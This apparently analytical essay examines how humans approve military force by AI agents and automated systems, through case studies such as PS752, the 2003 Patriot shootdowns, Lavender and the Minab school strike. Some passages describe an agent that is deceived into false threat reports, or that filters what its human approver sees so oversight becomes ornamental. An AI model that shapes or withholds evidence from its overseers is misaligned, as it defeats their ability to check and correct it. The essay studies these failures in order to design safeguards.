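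Approval can also become outdated. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes that a system should re-establish its authority from current conditions at the moment it acts. If an officer approves a shot and the speedboat turns away five seconds later, the gate should no longer let the patrol boat fire.

### The fast boat

One night a boat from the neighbour's side heads straight for the patrol boat, which is holding its position. The approaching boat is travelling at 40 knots, so it covers a nautical mile in 90 seconds.

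| Distance | Time left | What the agent proposes | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 4½ minutes | Hail the boat by radio and switch on a searchlight | Act: the step is reversible and within the limits |
| 2 miles, at the boundary | 3 minutes | Go out to meet it, on a course that crosses the boundary | Abort: the course leaves the permitted area |
| 1 mile | 90 seconds | Fire warning shots at an "armed boat", although the camera shows no weapon | Hand to a human: the duty officer ashore has 30 seconds to decide |
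| ½ mile | 45 seconds | Fire at the engine | Hold for up to 20 seconds for the commander's approval, then abort |

The duty officer looks at the camera feed, refuses the warning shots and speaks to the crew through the patrol boat's loudspeaker. At half a mile, the decision passes to the commander because a shot at the engine could easily kill someone. If she approves at the last moment, the patrol boat still has 25 seconds to fire, whereas a 45-second wait would have had the same effect as a refusal.

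The bounded wait solves the problem of slow review for this shot, because nothing irreversible can happen before she answers, but it does not give her more time to think.

The gate protects less completely against persuasion. Nobody can argue with it, but it relies on a form that the agent fills in. If a trick convinces the agent that a boat is armed, the agent will report this on a properly completed form, and the gate will pass the proposal up to the commander. Oktenli would have the system turn to a human whenever trust in its inputs drops, but this helps only if something detects the trick. A stronger safeguard would be to send radar and camera data directly to the gate and the people ashore, bypassing the agent.

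His remedies are weakest against steps that are harmless individually but add up to harm. He would tie the machine's freedom to how critical its target is, but this still assesses each action separately. Suppose the agent moves the patrol boat forty metres to block the fast boat, and then another forty. Each move is trivial, but after ten minutes the patrol boat may have driven the other crew onto the rocks. The navy could add limits on totals, such as time spent within 100 metres of another vessel, and require fresh approval when the boat reaches a limit. That only works for accumulations that somebody foresaw. Setting such limits would be harder still in a computer network, where distance has no obvious equivalent.

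### Losing the link

Suppose the radio link fails when the fast boat is a mile away. The duty officer never sees the request, so the gate aborts the warning shots after 30 seconds. The patrol boat still needs something to do next. Switching off is safe for a factory robot, but a boat with its engine off drifts, perhaps over the boundary. Returning home along a stored route is better, unless someone is also jamming satellite navigation.

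*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance craft that normally sails itself but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. A craft that loses its link to its operators cannot get that help, so it must keep the authority to avoid collisions, warn other vessels and leave, but lose its authority to use force.

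An enemy who knows that the patrol boat holds fire when its link is down can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Letting the boat fire without a link would usually be worse, because a broken antenna could then start a gunfight in disputed water. The navy can accept the risk of losing an empty boat more easily than the risk to the forty people on the platform, so it might authorise the agent beforehand to stop an uncrewed explosive boat heading for them, even with the link down.

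### When no answer came: Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at two bases in Iraq housing American troops, and its air defence crews expected retaliation. No AI agent took part, but like the patrol boat, the operator had a possible attacker on his screen, very little time and no reply from his command.

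The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the shootdown, partly from Iranian reports. Iran says the air defence unit's direction system was off by 105 degrees, which would have made an airliner leaving the airport look like something arriving from the direction of Iraq. At 06:13:56 the operator classed the airliner as a threat, probably a cruise missile. Iran says he reported it 23 seconds later but his message never reached the coordination centre. He fired a missile 20 seconds after that and a second one half a minute later.

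Under Iran's rules, an operator who cannot reach the centre and has received no command to fire is "not authorised to fire", according to Iranian investigators quoted by FlightGlobal. The rules therefore already included the default towards inaction that Oktenli recommends, but the operator was physically able to launch without the centre. If the Iranian account is true, a launcher that required a code from the centre would have prevented both launches.

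Canada's investigators have doubts about that account. They found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, but they could not confirm that he ever tried to call. Iran's aerospace commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more plausible. They also put much of the blame on those higher up who placed missile units on high alert beside an open airport and failed to notice the misalignment while other airliners took off.

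States are still disputing responsibility. Several of them brought a complaint to the UN's civil aviation body in 2024, according to an Iranian application to the International Court of Justice (2025), and the victims' association PS752 Justice lists that case as active.

A launch code would not have corrected the false bearing, and an officer at the centre who relied on that bearing might still have approved the shot. Another part of the system had the information that could have saved the aircraft. By Iran's account, the military had cleared the flight to start its engines at 05:55, about twenty minutes before the launch. A no-strike list that drew on those clearances and reached the missile unit would have given the operator a reason to stop, or a gate a basis for blocking the launch.

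### What waiting costs

Inaction can kill people too. Attackers usually try to destroy air-defence units first, so a missile crew that waits for permission may die waiting. One rough way to compare the risks is to let *p* be the probability that the approaching object is hostile, *H* the harm of firing at an innocent one and *L* the loss from not firing at a hostile one. Firing has the lower expected harm only if

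*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If killing an innocent crew is ten times as bad as losing the patrol boat, the navy should be more than 91% sure that the crew is hostile before it fires, compared with 50% if the two harms are equal. The law may still forbid a shot that meets this threshold. But the calculation shows why an uncrewed boat should usually wait, and why the answer is less obvious for a ship with three hundred sailors.

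Missile defence is the usual case for letting a machine fire without human approval. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), written for the US Army War College, treats it as a generally accepted necessity and separates it from other autonomous attacks. The argument is good as long as the target really is a missile, but the Iranian operator probably thought he was shooting at one. Authority to fire without approval should therefore depend on where the weapon is as well as on how it identifies the target, so a ship in an empty ocean can have more of that authority than a launcher next to an airport.

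Requiring approval does not help when the person giving it is confused. In the Red Sea, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly jets within about a minute and hit one, whose crew ejected. The investigation described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Requiring his permission would have been of little use, but a check against an independent, reliable record of friendly aircraft might have helped.

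### Approval in advance or at the moment of attack

People can also decide what an agent may do before the mission, when they have time to think. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would consult experts, set out what an autonomous system may do in future circumstances and accept responsibility for it.

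She is concerned with machines that act too fast for a person to follow, machines that act so slowly that nobody can stay alert, and swarms in which too much happens at once. She proposes rehearsing their use in simulation. Engineers would slow down a cyber countermeasure so that commanders could work through each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that commanders could see all of it at a human pace. Engineers would also run a swarm through many risky situations and show commanders the results. She leaves open which legal limits and prohibitions a particular directive should contain.

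The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas the people in the fast boat have agreed to nothing. A doctor can also judge whether the patient's instructions fit what has happened, but once the link has failed, only a machine is left to interpret the directive. Devitt says that people are responsible only for what they could reasonably foresee, so her proposal is much better suited to a narrow task that commanders have rehearsed than to an agent that invents its own intermediate goals.

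In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for giving machines more freedom. They think "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them. They look instead to mission command, the practice in many Western forces of telling subordinates the purpose and desired result and letting them work out how to achieve it. But when they ask whether machines can meet its principles, they answer "yes and no" for several.

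Mission command works partly because a good lieutenant will depart from a plan that no longer serves its purpose. A commander who restricts an agent's use of force has decided that the agent may not exercise that discretion over force. The commander's intent can still help the agent choose among permitted actions, such as whether to hail a fast boat again or move out of its way, but it should not be used to justify actions outside those permitted.

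Deveraux comes closest to treating preparation as sufficient. He argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He thinks a certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has exercised the judgement needed to launch the weapon. He also proposes checklists of restrictions for each mission and investigations when something goes wrong, and warns against keeping release authority at needlessly high levels. This approach would work tolerably well for a munition sent against warships in open water, but on the patrol boat it would require a staff meeting on Monday to decide whether a stranger encountered on Wednesday night is hostile.

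Someone who approves a strike live knows the current situation, which planners writing rules in advance cannot know, but has hardly any time to reason about it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes an officer who receives an AI-generated target recommendation and has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. His legal adviser has thirty seconds. The software belongs to a coalition partner, and the officer spends part of his time asking whether he is working to the partner's standard or Australia's. Under such pressure, he may simply accept the machine's recommendation. One remedy in the article is to require a second approver for riskier strikes, with a maximum delay fixed beforehand, though this still uses up some of the ninety seconds.

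For the patrol boat, the navy could decide in advance the things that will not change by Wednesday: the area, the no-strike list, the route home and the few threats to the platform that the boat may stop without asking. An officer would still have to approve any force against people when the situation arises. The advance permissions should expire after a few hours unless someone renews them, because a boat that has lost its link will not receive an order withdrawing them. Governments do change their minds, as Britain did twice in March 2026 about the use of its bases.

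## Does the human who approves an action really check it?

An officer who must approve force against people makes an operation safer only by refusing the right proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can prevent this. It can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

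Distrusting a system's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Automation bias persists when machines become more accurate, and may get worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has watched a system get 99 targets right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

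### What experiments have measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

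People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. The main finding is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and a switch was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

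In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

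Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were much better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who can recognise an aircraft themselves are still less likely to be misled by bad advice than people who are guessing.

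Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, almost the same rate as the public. That would make distrust a far more common problem than over-trust, but the figure is probably much too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. They counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected good advice.

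Both experiments probably understate how easily a machine's advice could mislead someone who approves strikes. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, but an approving officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. In the easier rounds, the picture also contained enough information to find the right answer. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

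### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile on a course straight towards them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

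The crew checked the computer's classification in the only way they could, but that check also failed, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment, although the inquiry could not prove this. They could not see the aircraft, and their battery lacked its normal link to headquarters, where someone might have had more information. Waiting might have helped, since the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed, but the crew had a strong reason not to wait because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

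Horowitz and Kahn describe both shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid set off the failures, and the established practice of favouring automatic settings made them more likely. The crews' share of the blame therefore depends on their training and orders as well as on what they did in that minute.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said that during the early weeks of the war they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was a man. They reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about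 one case in ten.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that approval took only seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

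Both accounts could be partly true. A rule that requires independent examination does not show how long analysts spent on it, and analysts can rush even when a commander has also set a low standard of confidence. Records of who opened which file, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any. The 20-second figure is therefore best treated as testimony from a few officers about one period of the war.

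At 20 seconds per proposal, one person would review 180 proposals an hour. If one in ten were wrong, a reviewer who caught half of the errors would still approve nine wrong proposals every hour.

| Question about a proposed target | Can a person answer it in 20 seconds? |
|---|---|
| Is it of a permitted type, in the permitted area? | Yes, though software can do this faster |
| Is it on the no-strike list? | Yes, with the same caveat |
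| How old is the newest image? | Yes, if the date is on the screen |
| Is the building still what the database says it is? | No, unless the picture makes it obvious |
| Does a second, independent source agree? | No, unless someone has already found one |
| Who is inside now? | No |
| Is the expected harm to civilians excessive? | No |

In 20 seconds, a person can do little more than repeat checks that a computer could have made. The important exception is the date of the image, which can give an officer a good reason to refuse even when there is no time to find out the truth. If the target is a building, withholding approval for a day usually does little harm.

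### The school in Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab shows how a mistake can get past many people. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies heavily on unnamed officials who took part in it. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, though *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a figure of at least 175 dead in March.

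Parts of this account do not depend on those officials. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the military compound next to it. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Turse reported that a preliminary American inquiry in March attributed the strike to a "targeting error". United Nations investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026). They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Their findings do not bind a court, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

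According to the officials, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, and someone who looked closely at even that old picture might have recognised a school.

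Nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent checking each target. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff preparing the target list used Maven to do much of the work in minutes instead of hours, because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could have approved 1,000 of them in under six hours. At 20 minutes each, the same number would have taken 333 hours, or about 42 people working an eight-hour day. That is not many people for a planned attack by the American armed forces, though imagery specialists may have been scarce.

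Secretary Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign. None of these specialists reviewed the school. Such a review was optional, though routine in recent years, and the officials could not say whether it would have revealed the mistake. Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, was also optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it.

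### What AI had to do with it

Claims about AI's part in the strike go further than the evidence. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the information that has emerged since then concerns the list of targets, not a weapon that chose its own target. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not show that Claude suggested the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision.

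The better-supported claim, made by the officials, is that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. The school's site was entered into Maven with its wrong classification and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

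If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, which neither of the aircraft experiments could measure. Staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, when Maven may not have been checking for that sort of problem at all. The mistake could have happened without AI, since American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was already sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Maven probably changed how many entries went through in a day and how confident people felt about them.

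### Choosing what the approver sees

An AI agent can weaken the final check even when nobody rushes it. Suppose a commander asks an agent to find the boats that threaten shipping in a strait. The agent decides which drones to send and which reports to believe, finds sixty boats and shows an officer the ten it considers most dangerous. The officer can reject any of the ten, but she does not see the other fifty or know that the agent never sent a drone to check whether one of the ten was a ferry.

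Ordinary targeting software also ranks and filters, but engineers decide beforehand what it looks for and when it must consult a human. The kind of agent that worries Davidovic makes both decisions itself. It can accept weaker evidence because of a similar case in its memory, such as one in which the shade of a tree changed a vehicle's apparent colour. Even if its designers write a rule about when to consult a human, the model has to interpret it. The agent may also have to reconcile a drone feed showing four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and intercepted fuel requests that suggest a different number. The officer may then see a convoy on her screen but not the disagreement between the sources, which was the best reason to doubt the target.

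In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode (2025) similarly warns that, with AI systems in general, a human in the loop can be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision. She adds that automation bias worsens under the stress typical of war, and that focusing on the final click distracts from earlier choices, such as how people prepared the data.

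A final approval can still be useful. An officer who knows that a ferry crosses the strait at noon can refuse the target, however the agent arrived at it. But the check then depends on what she happens to know, because everything on her screen comes from the agent. One way to test how much the agent shapes her decision would be to give the raw data to a second team and compare the ten boats they pick with the agent's selection.

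### Building the commander's preferences in earlier

Perhaps human judgement should come early if the important choices do. Developments Today describes a proposal called "Synthesized Command & Control", which first appeared in Breaking Defense. Its supporters want engineers to translate a commander's preferences and intent into constraints and guidance for the software before it generates any options. They argue that asking for human approval at every step would lose AI's speed, and that asking only at the end leaves the human with formal authority but little influence.

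For the strait, the commander might tell the agent never to propose a boat it has seen carrying passengers, to prefer targets far from fishing grounds, and to show any conflict between sources instead of resolving it. These preferences would affect all sixty boats, including the fifty that nobody sees.

Intent is hard to put into code. Commanders' instructions can be ambiguous, their staff may disagree about them, and, like any approval given in advance, they can go out of date. Developments Today acknowledges these problems and calls the idea a framework rather than a finished solution. If a language model translates commanders' preferences into code, somebody also has to check its interpretation of them.

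Setting preferences also doesn't correct errors in the data. A commander who told the software to put Revolutionary Guard naval sites first would have moved the school in Minab up the list, because the database recorded it as such a site. A rule against proposing any building without a recent image would have been much more useful. The proposal lets commanders decide in advance what the software should prioritise, which is a good addition to a final check but a poor replacement for it, because somebody still has to find out whether the building is a school.

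### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported way to get approvers to check an action is to give them independent information. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

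For a building, independent information might be a new photograph or a public map. NDTV reports that several targeting experts want automatic checks against sites such as Google Maps, and a person to investigate anything odd. The revised American targeting doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that this had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but hard to assess from outside, and a tool that re-reads the same database will tend to repeat the database's mistakes.

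The case for a minimum review time has two weaknesses. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. Extra time also helps only if the officer has a way to use it, because looking longer at a wrong label does not correct it.

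Similarly, a written reason prevents a mistake only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab wrote them down, but in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Written reasons do make it easier to find out afterwards why an officer approved a target, and having to write "newest image: 2019" might make the officer stop.

Planted test cases are the most direct way to measure whether people check. Supervisors add proposals they know to be wrong to the queue and count how many the approver catches. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. In the aircraft experiments, too, researchers could measure automation bias only because they knew which advice was wrong. Neither the airport practice nor the aircraft experiments show that regular testing would make officers check better. The tests must also be realistic, and supervisors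 need a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If an officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Many organisations would find it easier just to monitor how often people refuse. This can be badly misleading, because the refusal rate mixes good refusals with bad ones. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the officer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that she refuses by mistake. Then

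refusal rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An officer's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the officer catches wrong proposals. If 2% of proposals are wrong, an officer who catches half of them and mistakenly refuses 1% of the good ones refuses about 2% of all proposals. So does an officer who catches none of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the good ones. Supervisors can tell the two apart by planting cases to which they already know the right answer. A refusal rate of zero over thousands of proposals should still worry a commander, as should a rate that falls sharply when the workload rises. But setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, since officers could meet it by refusing at random.

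None of this works if refusing to approve a target hurts an officer's career. The American order for an overwhelming first day put pressure on everyone to get through the target list quickly. A commander who wants real checks has to accept a shorter list on some days and make clear that nobody will suffer for shortening it.

### Blaming the person nearest the button

A person who approves an action that turns out to be wrong may be blamed for a failure in an automated system that he or she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

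The Patriot crew could easily have filled this role. They fired the missile, but other people had written the classification software, chosen the settings and sent the battery out without its normal link to headquarters. A hurried approver fits the role even better, because the organisation can point to a signature.

In the Minab case, Central Command says that humans made the final decisions. Palantir says that the data was not its responsibility, and people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government was mainly responsible for data quality. That leaves the blame with the staff who "over-relied" on Maven, and "over-relied" already implies that much of the fault is theirs. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias, in which a person trusts a machine more than its record justifies, from cases where standing procedures tell the person to trust it that much.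 In those cases, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

The idea can also excuse too much. An officer who had an old photograph in front of her, enough time to look at it and real power to refuse should answer for approving the target. To judge her fairly, investigators would need to know what was on her screen, how many other targets she had to approve that day and what had happened to colleagues who refused. The public knows none of this about Minab. In October 2026 Pentagon officials were planning to hold back their report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

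## How do several states or agencies authorise the same use of force?

When several organisations share an operation, they may use multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more separate organisations to approve an action before it can proceed. This can prevent one officer's carelessness from deciding the outcome. A dual key is a form of multi-party authorisation with two holders, either of whom can prevent the action.

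Most existing designs for joint authorisation come from nuclear weapons and air campaigns. They differ most in how easily someone can bypass them. The simplest requires two soldiers to agree and involves only one organisation.

| Design | Who can start the action | Who can stop it | Who can get round the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in one unit | Both together | Either of them | The two of them, if they conspire |
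| Physical keys held by two states | Both governments, through their officers | Either government | Whoever has the weapon and time to tamper with it |
| Coded lock | The state that holds the code, with the ally that carries the weapon | Either of them | Anyone who obtains the code or defeats the lock |
| Allied approval of targets | Planners, who propose them | Any government that reviews them | A state that flies missions outside the shared process |
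| National veto or caveat | Coalition headquarters | Each state, for its own forces | Headquarters, by sending another state's aircraft |
| Host state's consent | The state that flies the mission | The host, for its own bases | The flying state, by using other bases |

### Keys and codes

In the launch centre of an American Minuteman missile, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops an officer from acting alone, but it doesn't protect against a reckless order, because both officers answer to the same commander. In a history of nuclear locks, Bellovin (2004) quotes a contemporary who worried that General Power, the head of America's bomber force, "was not stable".

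Under a 1958 agreement, the British and American governments had to decide jointly on any launch of the American Thor missiles that the Royal Air Force operated from 1959 to 1963. There were eventually 60 missiles, and their nuclear warheads stayed in American custody. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), orders reached each squadron through separate British and American channels. The British officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

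The keys were less reliable than the agreement implied. In 1960 a British officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. Engineers then corrected the fault in all the missiles. One launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. The two vetoes were also unequal, because only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden a British refusal, but that it may have been possible for a British crew to arm a missile without American consent.

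The need for speed had already weakened another safeguard. Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, but preparing the missiles for launch would then have taken 24 to 57 hours. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 officials decided to keep the warheads fitted so that the missiles could launch in 15 minutes. After that, the only real American control was one of the keys.

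An officer may also be able to use a state's key without a decision from its government. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Britain's Bomber Command, remembered trying to reach the Air Ministry throughout the Cuban missile crisis and getting no answer. He already had delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. His senior staff officer, however, remembered continuous contact with London. If Cross's account is right, he held the British half of a joint decision while unable to reach his ministry.

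The Thors never had coded locks, which keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The National Security Archive reports that officials wanted the locks in case an ally seized a weapon or somebody psychotic tried to fire one. Bellovin says American generals resented the implied distrust and feared that the locks would make weapons unreliable. They changed their minds because locked weapons could be kept nearer the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

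Under NATO's nuclear sharing, an allied aircraft would deliver an American bomb. Either country can prevent this, the United States by withholding the code that arms the bomb and the ally by keeping its aircraft on the ground. Allies that supply neither have much less say. According to the National Security Archive, NATO's 1962 guidelines required the United States to consult them on nuclear use only when time permitted. This requirement did not give them a veto.

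### Nineteen governments and one target list

NATO and the United Nations had earlier shared a dual key over air strikes in Bosnia, meaning both had to approve them. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the violence in Kosovo. Its 19 members worried about civilian deaths and losing public support, so several governments reviewed individual targets. Short recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved the fixed targets, such as bridges and headquarters. He could attack tanks and other mobile targets whenever he liked, but he thought they were the wrong targets and wanted to hit the Yugoslav leadership.

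In the Kosovo air campaign, the commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, but 495 of them also needed approval from higher authorities, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The extra review often took two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still awaiting approval when the war ended. Governments sometimes withdrew approval while aircraft were on their way. They could also undermine a plan by approving only part of it. Planners submitted several targets at an oil refinery to stop its production, but they got permission for only some, and the refinery was left partly working.

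Some senior American officials told GAO that the war took two or three times as long as it would have without these constraints. Nobody can test that estimate, and it comes from officers whose own authority the reviews reduced. GAO notes that the alliance stayed united, perhaps because of the restraint. Some officials doubted that the allies would have begun the campaign if they had expected it to last almost three months.

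The allies later let the commander approve fixed targets himself if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. The United States planned some missions, including stealth bomber flights, outside the shared process, so the reviews did not cover every mission.

On paper, NATO now reserves fewer decisions for governments. Under its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), the North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, authorises the rules of engagement and decides which people and places go on the no-strike list. The military commander, advised by lawyers and intelligence staff, chairs the board that validates targets. A second board sets priorities, and national representatives attend it if required.

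The 778 targets of 1999 average about ten a day. If an alliance wanted several capitals to review each target on a list as long as the one for the first day of the war with Iran, it would have to slow down or approve categories of targets instead.

### Vetoes over one's own forces

In most coalitions since Kosovo, a government controls only what its own forces do. It can set limits on them in advance, known as national caveats. Britain, for example, bombed Islamic State in Iraq from September 2014 but did not extend its campaign to Syria until December 2015. A few British pilots serving with allied forces had flown strikes in Syria before then, so a caveat on a country's aircraft does not necessarily apply to its personnel serving with allies.

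For decisions on the day, a government appoints the officer who holds the red card. A team of legal and intelligence experts supports this officer, according to the Intimacies of Remote Warfare project at Utrecht University. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how an American headquarters assigns targets to jets from several countries, each of which can strike only after its own national team approves. Ground commanders can hold similar powers, as a British general did in 1999 when he refused an American order to block Pristina airport.

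A veto over targets can restrict a coalition much more than a veto over one's own forces. Suppose planners propose 100 targets. Country A's rules permit 80, country B's permit 60, and 50 are acceptable to both. If both countries must approve every target, the coalition can attack 50. If each controls only its own jets, the coalition can attack 80 + 60 − 50 = 90, because headquarters can assign targets that one country refuses to the other's aircraft. The Kosovo reviews worked roughly like the first arrangement. A red card works like the second, so the people at the target may not notice that a country has played one.

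It can still protect them when no other aircraft is near enough or carries the right munition. Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019) reports similarly mixed findings from the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Cautious members may veto strikes likely to kill civilians, but parallel chains of command make it harder to prevent civilian harm and to account for it afterwards.

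### Consent to use a base

A host state's consent works like a red card, except that the host controls runways instead of aircraft. Britain describes American use of force from British bases as a joint decision. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked what legislation this was based on, and the minister named none in his answer, *USA* (Carns, 2026). He said Britain talks to the Americans about the nature and purpose of their activity.

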